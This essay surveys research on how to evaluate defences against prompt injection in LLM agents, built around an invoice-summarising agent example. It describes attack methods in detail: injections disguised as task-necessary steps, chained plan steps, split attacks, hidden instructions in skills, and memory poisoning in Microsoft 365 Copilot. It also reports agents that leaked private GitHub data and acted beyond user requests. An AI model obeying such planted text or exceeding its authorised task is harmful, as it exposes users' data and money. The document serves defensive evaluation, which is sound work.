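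They did not test Task Shield, and their criticism of it conflicts with its published algorithm. They say it puts the user's task in the system prompt and relies on the agent to follow it, without checking whether the next action follows from the task. In the published algorithm, Task Shield scores every proposed tool call against the user's instructions and blocks any call with a total score of zero. Its weakness is that the model doing the scoring may read the attacker's text. The jump from 21.7% to 41.8% can't show how much an adaptive attacker would gain from that weakness.

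*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) describes adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to have attack success rates near zero. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, and human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

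Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have also tested "out-of-band" defences, such as Progent and CaMeL, mostly with static attacks. These defences enforce a policy outside the model. They should be harder to beat, because the attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy permits, not just avoid detection. To test this, Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged three runs. The attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence, 4.2% with Progent against static attacks, and 2.6% with Progent against an adaptive attack they wrote by hand.

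The 2.6% is encouraging but weak evidence. An attacker who knows about the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the lower figure suggests that the handwritten attack wasn't very good. The team used only one template and did not try automated optimisation.

In the APEX developers' tests on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, however, adapting the attack raised its success rate almost as much against CaMeL (from 10.75% to 26.25%) as against MELON (from 12.50% to 29.50%). Enforcing a policy outside the model therefore isn't enough if the policy permits too much, as the one written for this test may have.

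Adapting the attack to Task Shield helped only a little. Successful attacks rose from 0 to 1 in 44 cases on SkillInject and from 63 to 67 in 150 cases on SCR-Bench, but the attacker had at most five attempts at each case. The 20.23% figure with Gemini came from a static attack, so an attacker who adapted to Task Shield might succeed more often.

The number of attempts can change the result completely. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against adaptive attacks in coding environments. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate after k attempts would be

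1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ

which gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The real rate rises more slowly, presumably because some cases are much harder than others. It still rises far enough that a figure for one attempt says little about an attacker who can send a hundred emails.

Ji and colleagues argue that static attacks are a reasonable main test, because real attackers usually have little computing power and don't know which defence they face. This is probably true for most of the crude injections on the public web. The argument is less convincing for an open-source defence, since an attacker can run a copy and test attacks on it.

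### When the final answer hides the attack

An attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the user finds out about the attack. Suppose the invoice agent emails both Dana and the stranger. The user can warn someone if the agent reports both emails, but has no reason to look further if it reports only that Dana has the summary. *Will the User Ever Know?* calls the first case an overt success and the second a covert success. It defines the covert success rate as the share of all attacked runs in which the attack succeeds and the final answer doesn't reveal it.

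Whether an attack is covert or overt depends largely on what the agent does last. The researchers examined 2,087 successful attacks on undefended agents. In 68% of the covert attacks, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's, while in 71% of the overt ones it went straight from the attacker's task to its final answer. An agent tends to report its most recent work, so if it returns to the user's task, its final answer is likely to leave out the attack.

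Two attacks can have nearly the same success rate but very different consequences. On the undefended Llama agent, one existing attack succeeded in 32.14% of cases but stayed hidden in only 2.63%. The researchers' own attack, which they designed to return the agent to the user's task, succeeded in 32.46% and stayed hidden in 23.81%.

Task Shield greatly reduced the number of covert successes, but the attacks that got past it were more likely to be covert:

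| Agent's model | Share of successes that were covert, undefended | Share of successes that were covert, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 89% |

These shares follow from the published rates for the new attack. The increase may occur because an agent whose call is blocked goes back to the user's task and ends its run on it. Whatever the reason, a developer can't count on users to notice the attacks that a checker misses.

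GPT-4o classified answers by whether they revealed the attack. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, it labelled 198 as covert and human annotators labelled 201, so the measure seems sound. But it covers only the final answer, and a user who can watch each tool call might notice more.

### Errors in the test itself

A test can also produce a believable but wrong number. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited one prompt injection benchmark and found four faults.

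The most basic problem was that 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent. The software placed an attack only if a description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it left the attack out without warning and still counted the run as an attack.

The benchmark also counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of the arguments. In the invoice example, an agent that ignored the stranger and emailed only Dana would count as compromised because it had used the email tool. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs both ways and found an attack success rate of 21.7% by tool name alone and 1.2% when the arguments also had to match.

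Third, some user tasks failed because they referred to files that didn't exist in the test environment, and the benchmark counted these as tasks the defence had wrongly rejected. It therefore reported a high rate of false rejections even for an agent with no defence. Finally, the benchmark saved only percentages, so nobody could discover the other faults from its results.

Correcting these errors completely changed some conclusions. The earlier benchmark reported that 62.8% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded. In Shaw's version, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed its instructions. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because the attacks were static and fairly subtle.

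Shaw's own measure of utility has a weakness similar to the audited benchmark's. It counts a task as complete if the agent used all the necessary tools, so an agent that emailed Dana a blank page would pass. AgentDojo avoids this by checking the result.

The audit covers only one benchmark, so it can't establish how common these faults are. But it shows why it is worth checking the recorded runs before trying to explain a surprising result.

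### What a check costs

Ji and colleagues criticise research on defences for focusing on task completion and neglecting false alarms and overhead. Evaluations need to count false alarms separately, because an agent can recover from one and still finish the task correctly, but use more time and tokens.

Counting every unfinished task against the defence can greatly exaggerate how often it prevents the agent from finishing tasks. When APEX was tested under attack, the agent failed 813 user tasks across six benchmarks. In 597 of them, APEX had not blocked anything the task needed, so the agent had failed by itself.

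How often a checker causes legitimate tasks to fail depends partly on how strict it is. Shaw tested a language model that judged each call a GPT-5.6 agent made against the user's request. Six of 52 clean tasks (11.5%) failed with the judge, compared with four (7.7%) without it, and the judge missed the only attack that succeeded. The judge's stated confidence poorly predicted whether a call was malicious. Shaw recommends that developers set the blocking threshold by how many false alarms they can accept, instead of keeping the default.

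Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Task Shield's published algorithm allows a rough estimate of how many model calls it adds. A clean run of the invoice task needs three calls to the agent's model: one to request the file, one to request the email and one to write the final answer. Task Shield adds at least six calls to the checker's model: four to extract instructions from the user's message, both tool results and the final answer, and two to score the tool calls. Scoring any instructions it finds in the text takes further calls. Jia and colleagues tested only one benchmark and one family of models, citing the cost of model queries.

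Delay doesn't always rise in proportion to token use. A checker can score several instructions at once, which uses more tokens without adding much delay. But a tool call can't run until its check is finished, so a task with many calls has to wait many times.

APEX's developers combine utility and security in one score by subtracting the attack success rate from utility under attack. On Agent Security Bench, APEX scores 85.1 and Task Shield scores 14.9. An agent that refuses everything rightly scores zero, but the score counts one more completed task the same as one fewer successful attack, which someone whose agent can make payments would probably not accept.

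### A test procedure

A developer could test a check on the invoice agent as follows:

1. Record the exact versions of the agent's model, the checker's model, the prompts, the code and the benchmark. Save every tool call with its arguments, the checker's decision and the final answer.
2. Run the clean tasks with and without the check, on the same setup, several times each. Taking the undefended figures from somebody else's paper can create a difference that isn't there.
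3. Make sure each attack can work. The planted text has to be in a document that the agent will read, and the attacker's goal has to be possible with the available tools. A scripted run that emails the stranger should count as a successful attack, and one that emails only Dana should not.
4. Run several kinds of static attack and report the most effective one separately. Jia and colleagues' three attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in 47.69%, 5.72% and 5.41% of cases, so an average of about 20% would have hidden how exposed it was.
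5. Let an attacker who knows the defence revise each attack in response to the results. Choose the cases and the number of attempts beforehand, and give the attacker the same number against the undefended agent.

The test should include attacks that use the right tool with the wrong argument, because a benchmark of added payments would miss the copy to a stranger. The results to report are:

| Measure | How to count it |
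|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Runs in which the attacker's goal was achieved, for each attack and after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Covert success rate | Attacked runs in which the attack succeeded and the final answer didn't reveal it, with a sample checked by people |
| Benign utility | Clean tasks completed with and without the check, including how many it lost and how many it gained |
| Utility under attack | Attacked runs in which the user's task was completed, stating whether runs in which the attack also succeeded count |
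| Wrongly blocked calls | Legitimate calls that the checker blocked, as a share of all legitimate calls |
| Tasks lost to blocking | Tasks that failed after the checker blocked a necessary call |
| Tokens | All tokens used by the agent and the checker, per task, including retries |
| Delay | Time from request to final answer, for a typical task and for the slowest 5% |

Each rate should appear with its number of runs. Shaw's zero successes in 43 attacks, for example, are compatible with a true success rate of up to 8.2%. Detecting small differences takes far more cases than most studies have. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 1,100 attacked cases for each defence to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% attack success rate from a 4% one, but AgentDojo's original version has only 629.

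## Injections disguised as part of the task

A task check rejects actions that don't serve the user's request, so an attacker can try to make an injected action appear to serve it. Suppose the invoice contains a note saying that its figures are provisional and that the supplier's website will show the final ones after the customer pays a small verification fee. The user only wants a summary sent to Dana, but if the note were true, paying the fee would help the agent write a correct one.

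A relevance test is vulnerable to this because the attacker can influence what counts as relevant. Under Jia and colleagues' definition, an action passes if it helps with something the user asked for, given the conversation so far, and the attacker has written part of that conversation. The attacker can't change the user's goal but can add a false claim about what the goal requires. A checker that accepts the claim will classify the payment as helpful. Task Shield blocks a call only if its total score is zero, so the payment gets through even if it is rated only slightly useful.

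*APEX* objects more generally that Task Shield, MELON and AttriGuard measure what drove an action rather than what the user authorised. The user never authorised a fee, even if paying it would help with the task.

### The GitHub case

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories and report problems in posts called issues. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack the security company demonstrated on a test account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing planted instructions. They asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published some of their contents on the public one in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The leak included the names of private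 projects and the account owner's salary and plans to move abroad.

According to Willison's commentary, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the planted issue praised the project but described the project author's lack of recognition as a problem to fix. The proposed fix began with reading a file from each of the author's repositories. Chang and colleagues classify the attack as on-topic because it uses the GitHub workflow the user had authorised.

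The demonstration had no task check. A strict one might have stopped the attack, because the user had asked the agent only to look at the issues. If the user had asked it to fix them, reading files and opening a pull request would have been normal steps. The agent's software asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

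### How much the disguise helps

The clearest measurement comes from Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They planted text in copies of popular websites to persuade agents to click through to a site the attacker controlled. For two user tasks, they also wrote a version of this text that mentioned what the user wanted, such as the details of a calendar event, and changed at most a fifth of the wording.

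In agents without a task check, this raised the average attack success rate across six models from 3.3% to 18.6% on the calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. Each figure comes from 210 runs. The effect varied widely between models. On the calendar task, successful attacks rose from 3 to 15 out of 35 runs with DeepSeek-R1, but only from 1 to 2 with GPT-5.

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested disguised instructions on four browser agents: OpenAI Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator. They planted comments on a travel website they had built and gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page. One comment led Do Browser to join the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on. The agent's stated reason was to "get a better summary".

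The researchers then ran 20 trials of each attack on Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks that stole a local file or posted on social media succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, and those that sent the agent to a phishing site or stopped it from working succeeded in 90% to 100%. These rates don't show how much the disguise contributed, because the researchers didn't test matching undisguised attacks. They also reworded some of the attacks for particular models, and all the models are now old. Operator had built-in protections, including confirmation requests and safety training, but the researchers didn't test a separate task checker.

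### Why broad requests make it worse

If a user asks an agent to "deal with" an invoice instead of summarising it, many more actions could plausibly help. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues found it hard to make Operator post a comment without asking for confirmation when the user asked only for a summary. When the user added that they were going for coffee and wanted the job handled "end-to-end", Operator posted an embarrassing comment without asking. They give no success rates for the two requests, so this example is only an illustration.

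A more specific request doesn't always help. Korgul and colleagues had agents check a job candidate's profile, and in some runs the user named the section to read. Naming the section lowered the attack success rate by 2 to 9 percentage points when the planted text was elsewhere, but raised it from 52% to 59% when the text was in that section.

The success of these injections also depends on the kind of question the user asks. Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested Agent-E, a browser agent that writes a plan, here using GPT-4o, and then follows it. Their attacker is unusual in that it edits the agent's stored plan instead of planting text on a web page. Injected steps written to fit the user's task succeeded in 94.7% of 75 runs when the user had asked for an opinion, but in only 18.7% of 75 runs when the user had asked for a fact.

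Agent-E can find evidence against a false population figure, but it has much less evidence to check a planted step that names the most influential technology product. Both attacks changed the agent's answer without adding a harmful action. The 94.7% figure is therefore evidence that open-ended questions are easier to manipulate, but it doesn't show how often a checker would miss an extra payment.

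### Building a path to the attacker's goal

Patlan and colleagues also tried to make Agent-E send the user's private details to an outside website, which does require an action outside the task. Agent-E's planner compares the steps in its plan with the user's request, which is a simple form of task check, although the same model does the planning and the checking. Injected steps unrelated to the request never succeeded. Steps on the same topic succeeded 35.6% of the time, and a chain of connected steps succeeded 53.3% of the time.

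In one example, the user wants a recipe. The agent adds a search for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, then a lookup of the user's address to find the closest one, and finally a step that sends the address to the attacker's site. Each step seems reasonable after the one before, but the last has nothing to do with finding a recipe. A checker that compares each action with the previous step is therefore easier to mislead than one that compares each action with the original request.

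In a second test, on 45 web tasks, Agent-E also had two prompt-based defences. These greatly reduced how often ordinary injections from web pages succeeded, but chained steps in the stored plan still worked 46% of the time. The chained steps worked 63% of the time on Browser Use, which has no separate planner.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, built similar paths using only the content that tools return. Suppose the user wants to add an event to a calendar and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. The planted text first gives the agent a reason to search the inbox, and what it finds there gives it a reason to send the email. A language model wrote the attacks and could revise them over five rounds, with access to the agent's tool calls and reasoning. The table gives attack success rates:

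| Agent's model | Single direct injection | Linked steps | Linked steps, with an injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Linking the steps may not explain all of the striking increase for GPT-5.1. The attacker could also revise the linked steps, whereas the direct injection was a fixed text.

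The detector's success is surprising, because disguised text should be hard for a filter to recognise. It may have picked up on other features of the attacks, since the planted text in the published example also imitates messages from the user and the system. The only other defence tested against these attacks, repeatedly restating the user's request to the agent, helped much less. It lowered the rate from 79.9% to 66.7% for GPT-4o and from 21.5% to 20.8% for GPT-5.1. Jiang and colleagues did not test a task check.

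### Approving access the task never named

An approval screen suits this kind of attack because clicking "approve" can easily seem like a formality. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested agents in a browser where the user was already signed in. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed the export was blocked until somebody cleared an access review. A link on the page led to a real consent screen, where approving the request would give another application access to the user's account.

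In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker had added a task to register a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends information. The account's billing events would then go to the attacker.

Without a defence, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. With a harmless note on the page, none of the 92 runs attempted it. The attack's success rate depends on the note, though. In a separate test, a less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4.

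Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that page text was untrusted. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, the same instruction reduced the success rate to 1 in 10. That version marked the note as untrusted in the page's code and used the standard vocabulary of consent screens, so the model may have been responding to those cues. Such cues can make a defence look much stronger in a test than it is.

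The last defence was a check at the service that receives the approval. Before the agent started, the software fixed which application and account, or which webhook address, the user had authorised, and the service rejected anything else. The planted notes still misled the agents in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every resulting request. It accepted all 73 legitimate requests in runs where the user had named what to approve.

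In another test, the user named one account and the page requested access for a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in 5 of 5 runs, and the service stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and made no attempt in 8 runs.

These results are good evidence that the check works when it has the right permissions. They provide little evidence about how well software can derive those permissions from ordinary requests, because Hossen's software recognised only two fixed phrasings. The check would also reject a legitimate webhook listed in the guide, so the user would have to repeat the request with the address included.

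Blocking the agent didn't always end the attack, either. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the access themselves. Hossen recommends that the software report the service's decision directly to the user and treat the agent's summary as text that may contain the attacker's words.

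### Claims that a checker can't verify

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this problem has no complete solution. Whether an action is appropriate often depends on facts such as who requested it and who approved it. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act only if the claim is true, but the email reads the same either way. A policy of accepting such claims lets the attack through, while a policy of rejecting them blocks honest requests.

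Their argument is informal, but convincing when the checker has only the attacker's text to judge from. They also report that an automated attacker targeting such claims succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while static attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

The argument is weaker when the agent can get independent evidence, for example by looking up the refund in an approvals system that the sender can't edit. Rejecting claims also hinders some tasks more than others. An agent that only summarises invoices can refuse every request for a fee with almost no effect on its work, while an agent that processes refunds can't work without accepting some approvals.

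### Which defences should stop a disguised step

**A language-model checker** should stop a disguised step unless the planted claim misleads it. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing the checker only the user's request and the proposed action, to keep the claim from reaching it. This checker would probably reject joining a video meeting when the user asked for a page summary, but it might also reject legitimate steps whose purpose isn't clear from the request. Some of the attacker's words could still reach it inside the action, for example in the body of an email.

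*Will the User Ever Know?* comes closest to testing Task Shield against an injection disguised as a necessary step, but its attack presents the attacker's goal as a follow-up request from the user. He et al. describe but did not test another possible way past Task Shield, in which the attacker presents the injection as urgent data that the agent is supposed to pass on.

If permissions fixed in advance exclude an action, they should stop the agent from taking it, however convincing the note is. The permissions for the invoice don't include a payment tool, so the agent can't pay the fee. Hossen's results support this directly.

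A list of tools wouldn't have been enough in the GitHub case, because an agent that fixes issues needs to read repositories and open pull requests. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that allows only one repository per session. This should stop the leak without the need to interpret the issue, but it would also prevent legitimate work across two repositories. Invariant Labs gives no test results for the rule.

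The protection is weaker if the agent can gain new permissions during the run, because an injected step disguised as part of the task comes with a plausible reason for granting them.

Provenance checks should stop disguised steps that carry a traceable value. A rule that webhook addresses must come from the user would block one taken from a web page, and a rule against moving private data to public places would have stopped the GitHub leak. These are inferences from how the checks work. The consent screen is harder to check because the agent only clicks a button, while the application's name and the account are in the service's own records. A provenance check would need access to those records to determine what the click approves.

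**A masked rerun** gives mixed protection. Unless the note made the verification fee conditional on the user's request, the model would probably pay it again in MELON's second run, and the match would raise an alert. This is an inference, but in AttriGuard's adaptive tests, every attack that beat the defence made visiting a website look like a useful step.

A trained-in check such as RETA's should stop the step if the model does not let planted text define what the task needs. A model that accepts the provisional figures as fact could justify the fee from the user's request and judge that it had followed its training.

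Training against injections doesn't necessarily teach a model to respect the limits of a request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, whose training doesn't include a task check. The test emails invited a reply, but the user had asked the model only to read or summarise them. When the emails claimed that the assistant had prior authorisation, SecAlign replied 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the Llama model it was built from. Both models often overstepped the request even without this false claim, replying 85.1% and 49.8% of the time.

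## Attacks that stay inside the authorised task

Strict permissions can block the payment of a verification fee because it is an extra action, however well the attacker disguises it. With the false total, the agent takes no extra action. It sends Dana the summary as asked, but the summary gives the total as $50 when the user's company owes $500. The harm comes later, when Dana acts on that figure.

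An attacker can make an agent's summary give the wrong invoice amount in two ways. The attacker can leave the $500 on the invoice and plant an instruction to report $50, an example that Chang and colleagues use, or change the amount on the invoice without planting an instruction. A check that compares the summary with its source, as Sapien's can, might catch a wrong amount that came from an instruction, but not one already on the invoice.

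### Why permission doesn't establish truth

Suppose two invoices both show a total of $50, but an attacker has altered one of them. The user's request is the same in both runs, and so are the tool calls, their arguments and the source of every value. A check that relies only on these has to allow both runs or block both, as with the travel refund that may or may not have been approved.

Using a larger language model or a perfect record of provenance doesn't help, because the checker would still have the same information. It can establish that the user permitted an email to Dana containing the invoice's total, but verifying the total requires evidence from outside the invoice, such as the original order.

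One could object that an altered figure isn't prompt injection, since a human assistant would copy it too. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar question about exaggerated recommendations, which a reader may be unable to tell from ordinary biased content. Dana gets a wrong figure whatever the attack is called, but the objection suggests that some of the remedy lies outside the agent, in the controls a company already uses against false invoices.

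### Six properties that a task check can miss

Chang and colleagues published a taxonomy of prompt injection in November 2026. It classifies each attack by the planted instruction, the user's task and the system the agent runs in. There are nine dimensions, with two categories each. Three of them concern whether the planted text is hidden, encoded or conditional. The other six matter more here, and the table applies them to the invoice agent:

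| Property of the attack | Invoice example | What a check would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic | Planted text changes the reported total, instead of adding an advertisement | A way to tell the invoice's real information from the attacker's |
| Content-only | The agent emails Dana as planned, with a wrong total or an extra recipient | Every argument and the text of the email, with correct values to compare them against |
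| Task-preserving | Dana gets a correct summary, and so does a stranger | All the effects of the run, including those that don't involve Dana |
| Split across sources | The invoice refers to an exchange-rate sheet, where the attacker has put a false rate | Both documents together |
| From a trusted source | The attacker has changed Dana's entry in the contact list | Evidence that the entry is correct, such as who last changed it |
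| Changes the agent's memory | The agent saves a rule to send the attacker a copy of every future invoice | The change to memory, and later a record of where the rule came from |

An attack can combine these properties. Copying the stranger into Dana's email is on-topic, changes only content and preserves the user's task. Chang and colleagues note that an attack which changes only content and preserves the task passes two common checks, on which actions the agent takes and on whether it finished the job. By their definitions, the false total disrupts the task because the answer is wrong. The user can't easily notice this, since the agent appears to have done everything it should.

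Sometimes the text of a model's answer is enough to leak data. In one of the six real cases that Chang and colleagues classify, a user asked a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. Planted text led the model to include data from other rows in its answer, encoded as control characters. The macOS Terminal program interpreted those characters and sent the data out in a network request. The model didn't need a tool to send the data, so a check on tool calls alone would have had nothing to block.

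### Gaps in the benchmarks

Chang and colleagues also classified the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, along nine dimensions with two categories each. Pairing categories from different dimensions gives 144 combinations, and 19 of them (13.2%) appear in none of the benchmarks. The gaps are mostly among the less common categories, such as split attacks and changes to memory. Of the 36 combinations that pair two less common categories, 15 are missing.

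The 13.2% figure understates the problem for most developers because it counts a combination as covered if it appears in any of the nine benchmarks, and a developer who tests on only one covers much less. A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee variety either. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 attack texts but only four scenarios.

AgentDojo includes few attacks that plant false content. *Passing the Test You Trained On* describes all of AgentDojo's attacker goals as actions, though a few need only a text reply. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore little evidence that a defence would stop an attack like the false total.

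Chang and colleagues' 40 AgentDojo variants, described earlier, show that such gaps matter. Seven succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6-Luna agent that had resisted all the originals, and adding MELON did not reduce that number. A small classifier and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted instructions, each let through three, and CaMeL let through one.

CaMeL's result came with low task completion. Under attack, the agent completed only 27.5% of the user tasks with CaMeL, compared with 40% with the classifier and 90% with PromptArmor. PromptArmor looks like the best compromise here, but every attack variant contained an instruction for it to find. If the attacker only alters a figure, PromptArmor has no instruction to remove. The team did not test Task Shield. With only 40 cases, a difference of one or two successes means little.

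### Results on manipulated data

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of 200 cases in which the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. The cases are divided equally among five kinds of attack. In one case, the user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and the attacker has added a false correction to the amount. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but sends the wrong sum. In another, the user wants to transfer money only if an account holds more than $5,000. The balance field shows $100, but text the attacker planted in a description contradicts it.

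Wang and colleagues tested eight defences with GPT-4o-mini, including Task Shield, MELON and Progent. MELON and Progent stopped nearly all the attacks that made the agent switch to a different tool, but did little against false parameters, false conditions and corrupted calculations. The researchers attribute this weakness to the defences checking whether an action is allowed without checking the reasoning that led to it.

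How badly these defences fail is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that the defences showed no significant improvement on manipulated data, but in one summary they appear to report that attacks on the agent's reasoning succeeded less than 50% of the time with a defence and more than 70% without. That would be a real improvement, though still an inadequate one.

With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of AgentPI's tasks when there was no attack. In the APEX team's tests on AgentDojo, Progent had made the agent fail only one more task in 97. AgentPI's tasks depend much more on what the agent reads, so rules written from the user's request are more likely to block legitimate work.

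### Checking the evidence behind each argument

A defence can catch some false content by checking what supports it. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of everything the agent reads and does, and which steps led to which. It works in three stages:

1. When the agent reads something new, a language model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task, or makes a claim that nothing the agent has read from a benign source supports.
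2. Before an action that changes anything, another model traces each argument back to the passages behind it. If any of these are anomalous, a further check determines whether the benign passages alone would justify the action.
3. A final check compares the whole action with requirements taken from the user's request, so that content can fill in the details of the task without changing the task itself.

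Suppose the invoice shows $500 and a planted note "corrects" this to $50. ARGUS should label the note anomalous because nothing else supports the correction. It should then block an email that gives the total as $50, since the benign passages support only $500, and tell the agent what to verify. If the attacker has instead replaced the $500 itself, the false figure looks like ordinary invoice data and ARGUS has no basis for rejecting it.

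Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on their own benchmark, AgentLure, which has 320 attacks written to fit the user's task. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| Tool filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

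Despite its poor results on AgentPI, MELON stopped more attacks than ARGUS here. But it also prevented the agent from completing most of the attacked tasks, so much of its security may come from ending runs. ARGUS gave the best balance between security and task completion, although the agent still completed only about a third of the attacked tasks.

The result depends heavily on labelling the passages correctly. Without that stage, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%. In a separate test, the attack writers revised each attack with full knowledge of ARGUS, including which part had blocked the original, and the rate rose only to 5.9%. They tested each final version once, so an attacker who can keep revising might do better.

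ARGUS can look for contradictions only in what the agent has read. A developer could give it more evidence by having the agent fetch the purchase order and compare totals before emailing Dana. The attacker would then need to corrupt both records in the same way. The comparison adds little if the records aren't independent, for example if the supplier can edit the order.

Another option is to write rules about content for each kind of task. For invoices, a rule could require the total to come from the "amount due" field and equal the sum of the line items, or send unusual amounts to a person. *APEX* recommends constraints of this kind but does not test any. An attacker who controls the whole invoice can make the sums agree, so the most useful rules would compare the invoice with something the attacker can't edit. Such rules are practical for an agent that handles only invoices, but much harder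 to write for one that might do anything.

### Split attacks and trusted sources

Splitting an attack across several documents defeats a filter that examines each one separately. In a 2025 demonstration, the coding agent Devin was investigating a software issue when it read two web pages planted by an attacker, each containing part of the attack. The first led it to start a local web server that exposed its files and then to visit the second page. The second led it to open the server to the public internet and leak the address.

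A task check has an advantage here because it judges the agent's actions. A strict check should reject opening the server to the internet, because that does nothing to investigate the issue. But a programmer might start a local server for ordinary testing, and a check that ignores earlier steps might not connect the server with the agent's files. The check therefore needs a record of what earlier actions have made possible, as well as the next tool call.

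Attacks from trusted sources cause a different problem, because many provenance rules depend on labels assigned in advance. In another real case, a researcher took a legitimate skill package on secure programming and added an instruction in invisible characters. When the user invoked the skill, the hidden text directed Claude to run a command chosen by the attacker. The system treated the skill as trusted because the user had deliberately installed it.

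A rule that accepts any instruction from a trusted source would allow that command. Chang and colleagues argue that labelling a source as trusted should not authorise everything in it, and that the user's task should still limit what the source can determine. A task check could reject the command because it does nothing for the user's request. The check wouldn't help if an attacker changed Dana's address in the contact list. The list is supposed to supply the address, so a check that looks it up there again would get the attacker's address and approve the email.

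### A poisoned memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Many assistants save information about the user and use it in later conversations. An attacker who gets text into this memory can cause harm long after the agent has closed the document that contained it.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein that contained planted text and requested a summary. Copilot returned a normal summary, followed by a question about whether it had been helpful. If the user answered yes or no, the planted instruction took effect and Copilot saved a false preference about how the user wanted passwords and codes displayed.

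In later conversations, Copilot followed this preference whenever the user pasted in a secret. It displayed the secret in a web preview, which loaded a file from the attacker's server using an address that contained the secret. The user had received the summary they asked for, and the conversation that leaked the secret might have had nothing to do with Einstein.

A task check would have been most likely to stop the attack when Copilot saved the preference. Summarising Einstein's life doesn't require remembering how to display passwords, so a check that covered the memory tool could have blocked the call. The later leak would have been harder to stop, because Copilot called no tool and only formatted a reply in the way its saved memory indicated the user wanted.

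Microsoft fixed the memory flaw in December 2025 and the preview flaw in March 2026. According to its documentation as of April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, so a company could not have used that log to find out who was affected.

The consumer version of Copilot had a similar flaw, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. United Nations University reports that asking Copilot to summarise a malicious web page could add the attacker's instructions to its memory. The instructions stayed there even if the user changed their password or switched devices.

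### How a stored instruction becomes trusted

When an agent reads an email, the text arrives as a tool output, which many defences treat as untrusted. If the agent saves part of that text, the memory system may later insert it into the system prompt. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that this bypasses defences built for tool outputs. It also helps the attacker under the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt highest.

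Task Shield looks for planted instructions in messages from tools, so it wouldn't find one that entered through the system prompt, though it could still block any harmful tool call that resulted. A provenance check works only if the memory system saves the original source with each entry and restores that label when retrieving it.

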